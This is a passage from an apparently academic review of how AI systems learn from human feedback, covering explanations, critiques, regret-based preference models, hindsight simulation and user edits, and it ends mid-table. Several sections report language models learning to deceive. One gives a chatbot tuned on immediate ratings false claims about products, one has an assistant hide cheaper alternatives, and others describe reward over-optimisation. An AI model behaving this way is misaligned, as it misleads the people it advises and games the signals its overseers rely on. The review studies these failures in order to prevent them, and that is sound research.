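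The researchers compared the three kinds by giving programs messages of only one kind and testing them on 100 new layouts. Their best program averaged 58.2% of the maximum score with descriptions, 50.4% with evaluations and 31.7% with instructions. This ranking agrees with the simulations by Metz and colleagues, in which software wrote the descriptions, but the messages here came from people.

The best program also assumed that features teachers didn't mention were unimportant, and that a bare phrase such as "pink circles" meant approval. A version that interpreted messages literally scored only 40.6% with descriptions. When 148 more people taught the programs live, the best one averaged 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who could also see their own scores.

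The researchers also trained a neural network to interpret messages without these built-in rules. It handled praise, criticism and positive descriptions well, but misinterpreted descriptions of what was bad, which were rare in its training data. Explanations of failure describe what was bad, so a system that learns mostly from friendly teaching may be worst at understanding complaints.

### Naming the features that mattered

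Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to choose between two mushrooms and say which features had mattered. Each mushroom had six features, including colour, smell and weight. If a person names only colour, the program assumes she would have made the same choice if the two mushrooms had swapped smells or weights. It can swap the five unmentioned features in 32 combinations, including the original, so one answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons. An answer that names three features yields up to seven.

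In simulations, this method learned an accurate reward function from fewer examples than a program given only the choices. The reduction was greatest when only one feature mattered, as expected from the arithmetic. The full method also had people compare the mushrooms feature by feature, and each of the two additions to the choices helped on its own. The method also did better than choices alone in a flight-booking task, where a language model identified the relevant features from people's own descriptions.

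Peng and colleagues then tested the method with 36 people, in three groups of 12. Explaining did not seem to be a burden. People who chose mushrooms, compared their features and described what mattered were not significantly more frustrated than people who only chose. Yet those who chose and compared features, without describing anything, did report more frustration and took longer. This is odd, because the people who wrote descriptions had more to do, but with such small groups the result may be due to chance.

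The researchers also told participants which features made a mushroom tasty. The study therefore shows that people can describe a preference they were given, but not that they can identify the reasons for their own preferences.

After a failure, it is also risky for a robot to assume that a person doesn't care about a feature she didn't mention. If the coffee's owner says only "You were going too fast", the robot might conclude that she doesn't mind cups passing over her notes, when she may just have named the first problem that came to mind. Peng and colleagues limit this error by assuming that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant only at the values it had in that comparison.

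### Telling a robot what it did wrong

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a robot that people could correct by speaking to it. One program looks at the scene and issues a command in words, such as "pick up the bag", and a second program turns the command into movement. When a person says "stop" and then "move to the left", those words replace the first program's command. The researchers later trained the first program on these corrections so that it would give similar commands itself.

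Researchers tested a two-armed robot on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials for each evaluation. Live corrections raised its success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and the stage of the task. Training on those corrections raised its success rate when working alone by 15 to 45 points. The robot also began to correct itself, for instance by opening its gripper wider before retrying a grasp.

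Most of these corrections were instructions, though. "Move to the left" gives the robot an action but not the reason for it. The robot learned when people give such commands, but it did not learn a reward function. If a person said "Move to the left" because there was a vase on the right, the robot would have no reason to move right when the vase was on the left.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, combine a takeover with a sentence explaining it. A vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, turns the two into a *gated cost*:

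cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term)

The gate is 1 when the complaint applies and 0 when it doesn't. The correction term measures what went wrong, the task term keeps the robot making progress, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the person says, "Keep the cup level over my notes." The gate would be 1 when the cup was above the notes, and the correction term could be the cup's tilt in degrees. Without the task term, a 20-degree tilt would incur a penalty of 20 over the notes and 0 over the bare desk.

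The system then checks the proposed cost against the recording. The product of the gate and the correction term must be higher on average before the takeover than while the person was in control. It must also rise above a threshold at some point before the takeover. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the cost. The second check is easy to pass because the threshold is the lowest value recorded before the takeover while the gate was open, so almost any variation will exceed it.

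On later runs, the robot's original program generates several movements. When the cost passes the threshold, the robot predicts where each movement would lead and picks the one with the lowest cost. The original program does not change.

Bahety and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, with five to eight corrections for each. A rival method that trained the robot to copy the takeovers helped when the objects were in the same places as during the correction, but not when the objects or the room changed. The new method worked in both cases. In one task, placing a mug in a coffee machine, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, while the rival method reached only 28%, even with more corrections.

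In three further tasks on a real robot, with three to six corrections each, the new method completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. None of the other methods used gated costs without the spoken explanation, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the explanation.

The researchers also tested one correction, about hitting a coffee machine's steam handle, in ten new scenes. Each time, they drove the robot towards the handle, and it recognised the danger and avoided the collision. But because they set up a near-collision in every trial, the test doesn't measure how often the robot would apply the correction where it wasn't relevant.

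The method also works only for complaints that it can express as positions and distances. It could learn "not over my notes", but it can't represent "too hot" or "you gripped it too hard".

### Training language models on critiques

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used written criticism to improve a language model's summaries of Reddit posts. A person described each summary's most important shortcoming. A language model used this criticism to write five new versions, and the researchers had it estimate which best followed the criticism. They then trained a model to produce the chosen versions.

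The researchers had the same people both write summaries as demonstrations and choose between pairs of summaries. Judges then compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones.

| Training method, with 5,000 posts | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5% |
| Human summaries | 28.9% |
| Summaries revised after criticism | 31.3% |
| Revised summaries, plus a reward model that picks the best of 64 | 50.8% |

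The gap between criticism and demonstration is small enough to be due to chance. The last row comes from a separate evaluation, and the reward model learned from people's choices between pairs. Choosing the best of 64 summaries also worked better than criticism alone. This suggests that the models learned different things from criticism and comparisons, though picking from 64 summaries takes much more computing power than writing one.

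The critiques gave the model information it lacked. It fixed the most important problem in a summary 30.8% of the time when it revised without the critique, and 49.6% of the time with it. Choosing the best of five versions raised this to 57.4%. An edited summary with no explanation would not have shown the model which problem mattered most.

Ye and Benton (2026) test critiques against scores more directly in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, acted as the "expert" judge, writing a critique of a story and then giving it a mark out of 100. Because judging every story this way is expensive, they trained a reward model to imitate the expert and had Qwen3-8B learn from the reward model.

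The danger is *over-optimisation*, in which the writer keeps raising its score from the reward model while the expert's opinion of its stories falls. When the reward model had learned only from the expert's marks, this happened within 200 training steps in every round. A reward model that learned from the same number of critiques and marks stayed reliable for far longer. The writer improved as much with this model as it would have by learning directly from the expert, but needed only a third as many expert judgements.

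In a smaller test, the reward model learned as much from critiques alone as from critiques and marks together. In both cases, the writer made about 80% of the possible improvement. The reward model trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the one trained without critiques gave a score directly, so some of the advantage may have come from this reasoning and not from what the critiques said.

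The expert was also a language model, and it wrote each critique before choosing a mark. People often react first and explain afterwards, so their explanations may be less closely related to their judgements.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people look for a cause that seems plausible. Their answer is right when the real cause was noticeable and the sort of thing people expect to matter. Otherwise, they may sincerely give a wrong answer.

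In one experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view in their essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. After the vase breaks, its owner could make a similar mistake and sincerely tell the robot that she had always objected to the short route.

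The robot's owner might also be irritable because its motor whines. When the robot spills the coffee, she says it was going too fast, because speed is a plausible reason to be annoyed. If the robot believes her, it will slow down, and she will have to listen to the motor for longer.

One reply is that the robot can check her explanation against what she does next. In the spill example, "You were going too fast" implies that a slow trip over the notes is worth 4 points to her. If she also stops the robot on a slow trip, speed was not her only objection. To avoid another spill, the robot could make the slow trip with an empty cup or show her a simulation of it.

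Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, made a similar check after people had chosen. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic for homes. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained the choices.

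The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many people choosing homes had considered only one attribute, which made their answers easy to get right. Without these people, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had chosen, such as whether they had weighed all the attributes together or used a shortcut.

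Nisbett and Wilson could reply that anyone would guess size matters when choosing a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, which suggests that people know something about their reasons that they couldn't learn by watching their own behaviour.

But the experiment listed every attribute on the screen and asked about them soon afterwards, which makes it easier for people to notice their reasons. A whining motor would not have been on the list. The results support trusting people's explanations more when they concern visible features of a recent choice than when they concern a mood or an old regret.

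An explanation may predict a person's choices perfectly and still rest on an error. Someone who fears a harmless cleaning product would avoid it and say why, so the robot would still need a normative assumption to discount the fear.

### When a language model supplies the reasons

People seldom give full explanations, so many systems have a language model fill in the rest. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a reward model for images that learned from existing choices between pairs, recorded without reasons. A language model invented a reason for each choice, and about 72% of these reasons passed a check for consistency with the choices. The reward model needed 10 to 20 times less data than comparable ones. *RationalRewards* attributes this to what the language model already knew, so the invented reasons may describe general preferences better than a particular person's reasons for choosing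 an image.

A false reason can pass such a check. In the spill example, all three explanations are consistent with the correction. A language model would have to use its general knowledge to choose one, and would probably do well with ordinary complaints and badly with unusual ones. The gate in Bahety and colleagues' system has the same problem. If the person says "Keep it level" without saying where, the vision-language model has to decide whether she means everywhere or only above her notes. Both versions could pass the checks if the robot tilted the cup only above the notes.

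The system could ask the person to confirm its guess, but she might agree to any plausible reason. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. A language model first identified ten features that might matter in each area, such as privacy in the dilemmas or humour in the films. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw three statements about what they seemed to like or dislike, and could keep or remove each one. Others could change how strongly each statement applied, on a scale from "skip" to "love".

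The researchers then measured how well their program predicted choices it had not learned from, with and without these responses.

| What people could do | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (may be chance) |
| Change how strongly it applied | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their tastes that took their responses into account, even for the films in the first row, where their responses did not improve the predictions. A person's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, especially when a machine wrote it.

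The responses helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, which is also when a robot would most need an explanation. After a single spill, the robot could offer the person a choice that would distinguish between her possible reasons, such as a slow trip over the notes or a fast one around them. It would learn more from her choice than from asking whether it had understood her.

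## Training experiments that use regret

What the robot should learn from such a choice depends on what the person is comparing. She might prefer the trip that has cost her less so far, or the trip on which the robot made better decisions. Some experiments test whether people compare decisions, which the experiments score by technical regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. Other experiments train assistants on the judgements people would give after seeing how a decision turned out, when they may also feel regret.

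### Total reward or technical regret?

The usual formula in RLHF assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour, or *segment*, contains more reward:

P(first preferred) = σ(total reward of first − total reward of second)

Knox and colleagues replaced total reward with technical regret:

P(first preferred) = σ(regret of second − regret of first)

The function σ turns a difference into a probability: 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and 98% at 4. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is:

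regret = best possible total from its start − (reward during it + best possible total from its end)

Suppose a robot carrying coffee is five metres from the table, and the person loses 1 point for each metre it travels. The best possible total from there is −5. In one segment the robot moves two metres towards the table, and in another it moves two metres away.

| Segment | Reward during it | Best possible total from its end | Regret |
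|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the table | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the table | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The total-reward formula predicts that people will be indifferent between the two. The regret formula gives a 98% chance that they prefer the first.

When results depend on luck, the regret formula scores each action by its average result, assuming the best possible choices follow. A good bet therefore has no regret even if it loses. The two formulas agree if both segments start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no luck, so the difference matters mostly when people judge unfinished work or risky choices.

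### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that enough regret-based choices would show a robot how to act. Their proof assumes that the robot sees people choose between every possible pair of segments of a given length. No segment can have less than zero regret, and a segment has zero regret only if every action in it was the best available. The segments that no other segment beats therefore contain the best actions for every situation. Any reward function that predicts the same choices must rank the same segments highest, so the same actions are best under it.

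Choices based on total reward don't guarantee this. In one counterexample, a safe action is worth 0 points, and a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. A person who judges by total reward and never errs prefers winning to the safe action, and the safe action to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11 points. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. If she judged by regret, she would prefer the safe action when the prize was 9 and the gamble when it was 11, even in a segment where the gamble lost.

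Another counterexample concerns when to stop. A robot should reach its goal quickly if it loses a point at every step, but it should avoid the goal and keep moving if it gains a point instead. Switching from one reward to the other changes the total reward of all segments of the same length by the same amount, so choices between them based on total reward are identical in both cases. A robot could not tell from these choices whether the person minds each step or likes it.

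The proof relies on people recognising the best action when they see it, which Knox and colleagues accept is less likely when people lack expertise. The proof also concerns only what the robot should do. If a robot has to break either a vase or a cheap mug, breaking the mug has zero regret, even though the person objects to both. Technical regret alone can't measure how much the person dislikes the best of several bad options.

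### Choices in a delivery game

To find out which formula fits real choices, Knox and colleagues had people compare segments from a game in which a van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Participants learned these values by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

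On choices held back for testing, the regret formula gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, a modest advantage over total reward (54%) and guessing (50%). But among pairs of segments with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects, which supports the idea that they looked beyond the rewards in the segment.

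The researchers then used the choices to train programs to drive the van. With roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often than the total-reward formula did. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did. But the total-reward results relied on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected to improve that formula's performance. Without it, the total-reward formula led to driving that was worse than random.

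The participants already knew what everything was worth, so the experiment tests how people turn known values into choices. It doesn't show how well they would recognise good decisions in a conversation or a career. The regret formula also takes more computing power, because the program has to estimate the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers.

### Mistaking regret for reward

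Most RLHF programs assume that people choose by total reward. If people choose by regret instead, that assumption is wrong, yet the programs often work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. When people choose by regret, the "reward" such a program learns for each action is the negative of the action's regret, so the best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores less.

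In the coffee example, moving a metre towards the table should score 0 and moving a metre away should score −2. A robot that treats these scores as rewards will still go straight to the table. It may learn faster than it would from the true rewards, because each score immediately shows whether a move was good.

The danger is that the program can add the same number, such as 1.5, to every score without changing its predictions about people's choices.

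| Step | True reward | Correct learned score | Score with 1.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metre towards the table | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| One metre away from it | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

A robot that adds up these scores now gains a point whenever it steps towards the table and back. It could pace forever and never deliver the coffee. If the scores are too low, a robot may end a task it should continue.

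In simulated grids, Knox and colleagues compared this mistaken use of the scores with choosing the highest-scoring action at each step, which avoids the problem. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the bias for or against stopping correctly predicted which approach did better. They could reduce the bias by including segments in which the task had ended and nothing more happened. These segments give the robot a zero point, as does the empty stretch that Skalse and colleagues proposed.

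### What chatbot judges may be comparing

In RLHF for chatbots, people usually compare single replies, and developers train the chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply each time. If the scores are rewards, this procedure ignores everything that happens later in the conversation. It sets the *discount factor*, the weight given to later rewards, to zero. Knox and colleagues see no good reason to do this when a conversation has several turns.

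The procedure makes more sense if the scores reflect regret. A judge who prefers a reply because it is the better decision has already considered where it might lead, so the chatbot only has to choose the best reply now. *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023) suggests that RLHF may succeed partly because people judge by regret and engineers have unknowingly used a method that fits such judgments.

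This is still a hypothesis. The human data supporting it come from the delivery game. When people compare single replies, both explanations lead to the same training procedure, so a chatbot's success can't show which one is right.

### Changing how people compare

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game again to test three ways of making people's answers fit the formula. They displayed each segment's total reward or regret, taught people to calculate one of these, or changed the question. The changed question asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making, instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

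| Change | People in each group | Choices closer to total reward? | Choices closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not clearly |

Displaying the numbers only tests what is possible, because a robot that could calculate them would already know the reward function. Training could work in practice, but regret training did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. The researchers suspect that people were tired, and those who had learned to calculate regret did report more trouble concentrating. The untrained group was also already judging largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

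When people's choices matched a formula more closely, the robot did not always learn better. People who had learned to judge by total reward followed that formula closely in the original game, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the information that total reward leaves out.

Changing the question's wording could also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider how things turned out, but it moved their choices significantly closer to what regret would predict. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect.

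Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate judgements of outcomes and decisions, because each contains information the other lacks. However, the participants judged by values the researchers had given them, so the study can't show whether this kind of training would distort what people say about their own values.

### Why immediate ratings reward false hopes

When people rate advice at the end of a conversation, they can judge it only by the results they expect, and the assistant may have shaped those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such ratings therefore reward assistants for raising false hopes.

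Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A suitable television would be worth 1 point to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely recommends one, she buys it expecting 1 point and gets −1. The lie therefore scores one point higher than the truth in an immediate rating based on her expectations, but one point lower in a rating based on the outcome.

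In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training on immediate satisfaction affected a small language model, Llama-3-8B, in a simulated shop. When the model had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. After using multiple-choice questions to test what the model "believed", the researchers concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth, rather than become less able to identify it.

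### Judging a simulated outcome

The obvious remedy is to wait for the outcome before asking for a rating, but this can be slow, and it would expose people to the results of bad advice. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome instead, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS:

1. A simulated customer talks to a shop's assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
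2. A program called a *world model* predicts the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. A judge compares two such visits, taking the results into account, and picks the better service.
4. The developers train the assistant on these picks.

The world model predicts what a product is like without using the conversation, so the assistant can influence which television the customer buys but can't make that television look better by praising it. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no incentive to mislead people about outcomes.

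But an assistant could still exploit inaccuracies in the world model's predictions. If the model consistently overrated expensive televisions, the assistant would earn better judgements by persuading people to buy them. Breaking the link between the conversation and the predicted outcome removes one way to game the judgements, but the predictions still have to be reasonably accurate.

The researchers tested RLHS with small language models as assistants and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer, world model and judge. They measured *true utility*, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had the feature, true utility was the lowest price of any product with that feature divided by the price paid.

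In one experiment, an assistant trained on immediate judgements earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71, which means its customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on judgements made with hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. When the researchers used the assistant's own, smaller model to predict outcomes, true utility was still 0.12, so the predictions did not have to be very accurate in this simple task.

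### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people in the United States. Each person had a shopping list with one required feature, such as 8K resolution, and could ask an assistant about the feature and the price. The assistants had generated their replies in advance. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

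| Average result | Trained on immediate judgements (RLHF) | Trained on simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the RLHS assistant. However, people who gave higher immediate ratings to the service with the RLHS assistant also tended to get better results, while there was no significant relationship between ratings and results with the RLHF assistant. Developers may therefore learn more from early ratings when the assistant is already honest.

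The regret rate is an imperfect measure of felt regret. A shopper who bought a television because of a false claim may be angry with the assistant without blaming herself. The measure also misses anyone who regretted not buying, because they had no purchase to reverse. But it shows whether buyers wanted to undo their purchases, which may be more useful to an assistant than knowing exactly what they felt.

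### An easy test for hindsight

The human study tested the finished assistants, but no human judgements went into their training. To check the simulated judge, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare two shops in each of ten scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority every time, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting them all right.

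The scenarios also had a known right answer, because each customer had one absolute requirement that the product either met or did not. In such a task, the judge mainly learns from hindsight whether the assistant's claims were true, and a judge with the product list could have checked that immediately. The case for hindsight would be stronger if it also worked for choices where people discover only afterwards what matters to them.

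The other two simulated tasks, recommending restaurants and online courses, had the same structure. For example, a restaurant either served fresh pasta or did not. A real diner might get the fresh pasta she asked for and still regret going because the room was too loud. An assistant could learn this from the simulation only if the researchers had included how loud each restaurant was.

### Alternatives that the judge never sees

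One of the assistants trained with hindsight misled a customer by leaving something out. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant had information about three:

| Dishwasher | Price | Adjustable racks |
|---|---|---|
| A | $950 | Yes |
| B | $770 | Yes |
| C | $584 | Not specified |

It told the customer that only A was suitable, so the customer bought A and paid $180 more than necessary. The purchase had a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81, compared with 1 for the best choice, so its technical regret was 0.19. But the customer had a dishwasher with adjustable racks and no reason to return it.

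Armstrong warned about this failure, in which a system avoids regret by hiding the alternatives. Liang and colleagues note that it can happen because the judge learns only about the product the customer bought. When they gave the judge full information about the options, ratings matched true utility more closely. A simulation can provide this information, which real people rarely have.

### When the outcome depends on luck

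In the shopping task, buying the same television always has the same result. In other tasks, good advice can turn out badly by chance. A human judge who sees the bad result may blame the advice because of outcome bias and hindsight bias. Even a judge without these biases could teach an assistant the wrong lesson.

Suppose again that the short way past the vase has a one-in-ten chance of breaking it, while the long way loses 8 points because the coffee goes cold. This time the vase is worth 200 points, so the short way loses 20 points on average and the long way is better. If a judge compares one simulated result of each, the judge will still prefer the short way nine times out of ten, because the vase usually survives. An assistant trained on these picks would learn to recommend the short way. The judge picked the better outcome in every pair, but the picks did not record how much worse the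 outcome was when the vase broke.

This resembles Knox and colleagues' gamble example, in which choices between outcomes did not show whether the risk was worth taking. A developer could avoid the error by showing the judge 100 simulated trips at once, including about ten breakages, or by asking how bad each outcome was. Simulation has an advantage over real regret here because it can include all the trips on which nothing went wrong and nobody would have commented. But the simulated probability of a breakage has to be accurate.

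### Outcomes that take years

Liang and colleagues prove that a judge who sees far enough ahead will make nearly the same choices as one who sees everything. The distance needed depends on the discount factor. If it is 0.9, each step counts 10% less than the one before, and the steps after the first 50 can account for only about 0.5% of the possible total. If it is 0.99, those later steps can account for 60%. The method therefore needs the longest simulations for decisions with lasting consequences, such as choosing a career, and predictions about such decisions are also the least reliable.

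The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when decisions have many stages, and that people differ in how they value the same outcome. Whether a person would be glad in ten years that she became a nurse depends on her colleagues, her health and how her values change. A world model would have to predict all of these, and nobody could check the predictions before using them to train the assistant. If the predictions were too optimistic about nursing, the assistant could learn to give people false hopes that were consistent with the simulation.

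For shorter delays, developers can wait and ask real people. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), about 320 people rated their experience immediately and again two weeks later. At first, those who had used an AI chatbot to set goals gave ratings 0.86 standard deviations higher than a control group's. After two weeks, the difference was 0.32. The chatbot's users may have become less satisfied once they had tried to meet their goals, or their enthusiasm may simply have faded. To find out which, a developer would need to ask them what had happened in between.

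## What users' edits and follow-up complaints teach language models

Developers of writing assistants and chatbots may be able to learn what went wrong without asking people. People edit an assistant's drafts because they need the text, and they often tell a chatbot in their next message what was wrong with its last answer. Developers can collect records of both at little cost. But the person wasn't trying to teach anything, so the developer has to work out the purpose of each change.

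### One email, three signals

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to tell Tom that a report is late. It drafts: "Dear Tom, I hope this finds you well. The report is late because of Priya. Regards, Ana." She changes this to "Hi Tom, The report is late. Thanks, Ana" and sends it.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that an edit like this provides three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately.

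Ana's version is a demonstration. The developer can train the assistant to make that text more probable whenever it receives a similar request.

The edit is also a comparison, because Ana preferred her version to the draft. One common way to learn from comparisons is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It assumes that:

P(edited version preferred) = σ(β × [log(e / e₀) − log(d / d₀)])

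Here e and d are the probabilities that the assistant now gives to the edited version and the draft, and e₀ and d₀ are the probabilities it gave them before training. The formula gives 50% at the start of training. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of Ana's edited version and halves that of the draft, the result rises to 80%. Training raises this figure across all the edits in the data.

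Finally, the size of the edit can serve as a penalty. Ana replaced two words and deleted nine, so the penalty is 11, or 0.65 per word of the 17-word draft. A developer can train a program to predict this penalty for any draft, then train the assistant to write drafts with a low predicted penalty.

The number of word changes measures how much work Ana did, which may have little to do with how much she minded each problem. Suppose she would have been ashamed to blame Priya and only mildly preferred a friendlier greeting. Removing the blame took three of the 11 word changes, and the greeting, pleasantries and sign-off took the other eight. An assistant that reduced the number of changes as quickly as possible would fix the greeting first.

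### What the proofs assume about users

Misra and colleagues compare the three signals by how close each can bring an assistant to an ideal one, which needs as little editing as possible without straying too far from the original model. Their main assumption about users is a *balance equation*. For any two texts, y and z:

(chance of editing y into z) / (chance of editing z into y) = (chance that the ideal assistant writes z) / (chance that it writes y)

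If the ideal assistant would write Ana's version four times as often as the draft, Ana must be four times as likely to turn the draft into her version as to turn her version into the draft. The researchers also assume that the user has at least a small chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best possible response in a single edit.

Copying the edited text works well if γ is high. If γ is only 0.2, the edited texts may still be 80% as far from the ideal as the drafts were. An assistant that imitated them perfectly would be just as far from the ideal, however many edits it was trained on. Copying is therefore risky when people fix only the worst problem.

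Comparisons don't have this limit, because the edited version only has to be better than the draft. But the edits must cover the differences that matter. If users change greetings but never receive a draft that blames a colleague, the assistant can't learn about blame from the comparisons.

Learning from how much users edit each draft can also close the gap, and the proof doesn't need the balance equation. This method works best when the original assistant already writes good drafts fairly often and a simple rule can predict the amount of editing. All three results give a sufficient amount of data, which may be more than the minimum needed, so they are only a rough guide to which signal is most efficient.

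The balance equation is doubtful whenever one edit is easier than its reverse. Suppose the ideal assistant would write a long email and a short one equally often. The equation then holds only if people lengthen the short one as often as they shorten the long one. But people can delete a paragraph in a second, while writing one may take several minutes. An assistant trained on the resulting comparisons would learn to favor short emails.

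### Combining the signals

In Misra and colleagues' experiments, all the edits came from a language model, Qwen 3 32B, which played the user and edited emails and summaries to fit preferences the researchers had given it. A "strong" user applied every preference relevant to a text, while a "weak" user applied a random selection. The assistant, a smaller model called Llama 3.1 8B, learned from 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries and then wrote 200 new texts for a strong user.

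The table shows the average editing cost per word of draft, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copying and comparisons together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
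| Choosing between the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, training a model to copy users' edited summaries worked much less well when users had made only some of the necessary changes. Training on comparisons was less sensitive to incomplete edits, but in one case it left the assistant worse than no training did. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers had tuned the settings.

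The method in the last row keeps all three trained models and tries each in turn. It then favours the one whose output has needed the least editing, while still giving some chances to models it has rarely used. It was never the best method in the table, but its largest shortfall from the best was 0.159, about the same as the 0.161 for the method in the row above.

The experiments offer less evidence about cost. The researchers did not train an assistant to minimise predicted cost because they found the method hard to implement. They used cost only to help choose between models that had learned from the other two signals.

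### Putting the preference into words

The two writing tasks came from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Instead of retraining the assistant, they had it describe in words what the user seemed to want. Their program, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a request arrives, it finds the most similar past requests and combines the preferences it inferred from them.
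2. The assistant writes a draft that fits the combined description.
3. If the user changes the draft substantially, a language model suggests a preference that would explain the changes, and the program stores it.
4. If the user changes little or nothing, the program stores the description it has just used.

GPT-4 played the user in tests of CIPHER, a method that infers users' preferences from their edits. Its preferences varied by type of document and included bullet points for encyclopaedia articles and emojis for summaries of scientific papers. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that didn't learn. Programs that inferred the same preference for all types of summary needed more editing than the assistant that didn't learn.

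Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit summaries to fit an assigned preference. The participants left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from an assistant that had received the preference in advance. The test shows that people can apply an assigned preference, but not that CIPHER could discover a preference they already had.

Users can easily read and correct a description, but an edit usually fits several descriptions. CIPHER might infer "brief and informal" from Ana's edit. Her next few emails might then leave out blame only because they were short. If she later asked for a detailed account of the delay, the assistant could name Priya again, because its description contained nothing about blame.

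### What professional writers change

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu paid 18 trained writers to improve 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits and labelled each with one of seven kinds of fault, which the researchers had identified from an earlier round of editing.

| Fault | Share of edits |
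|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
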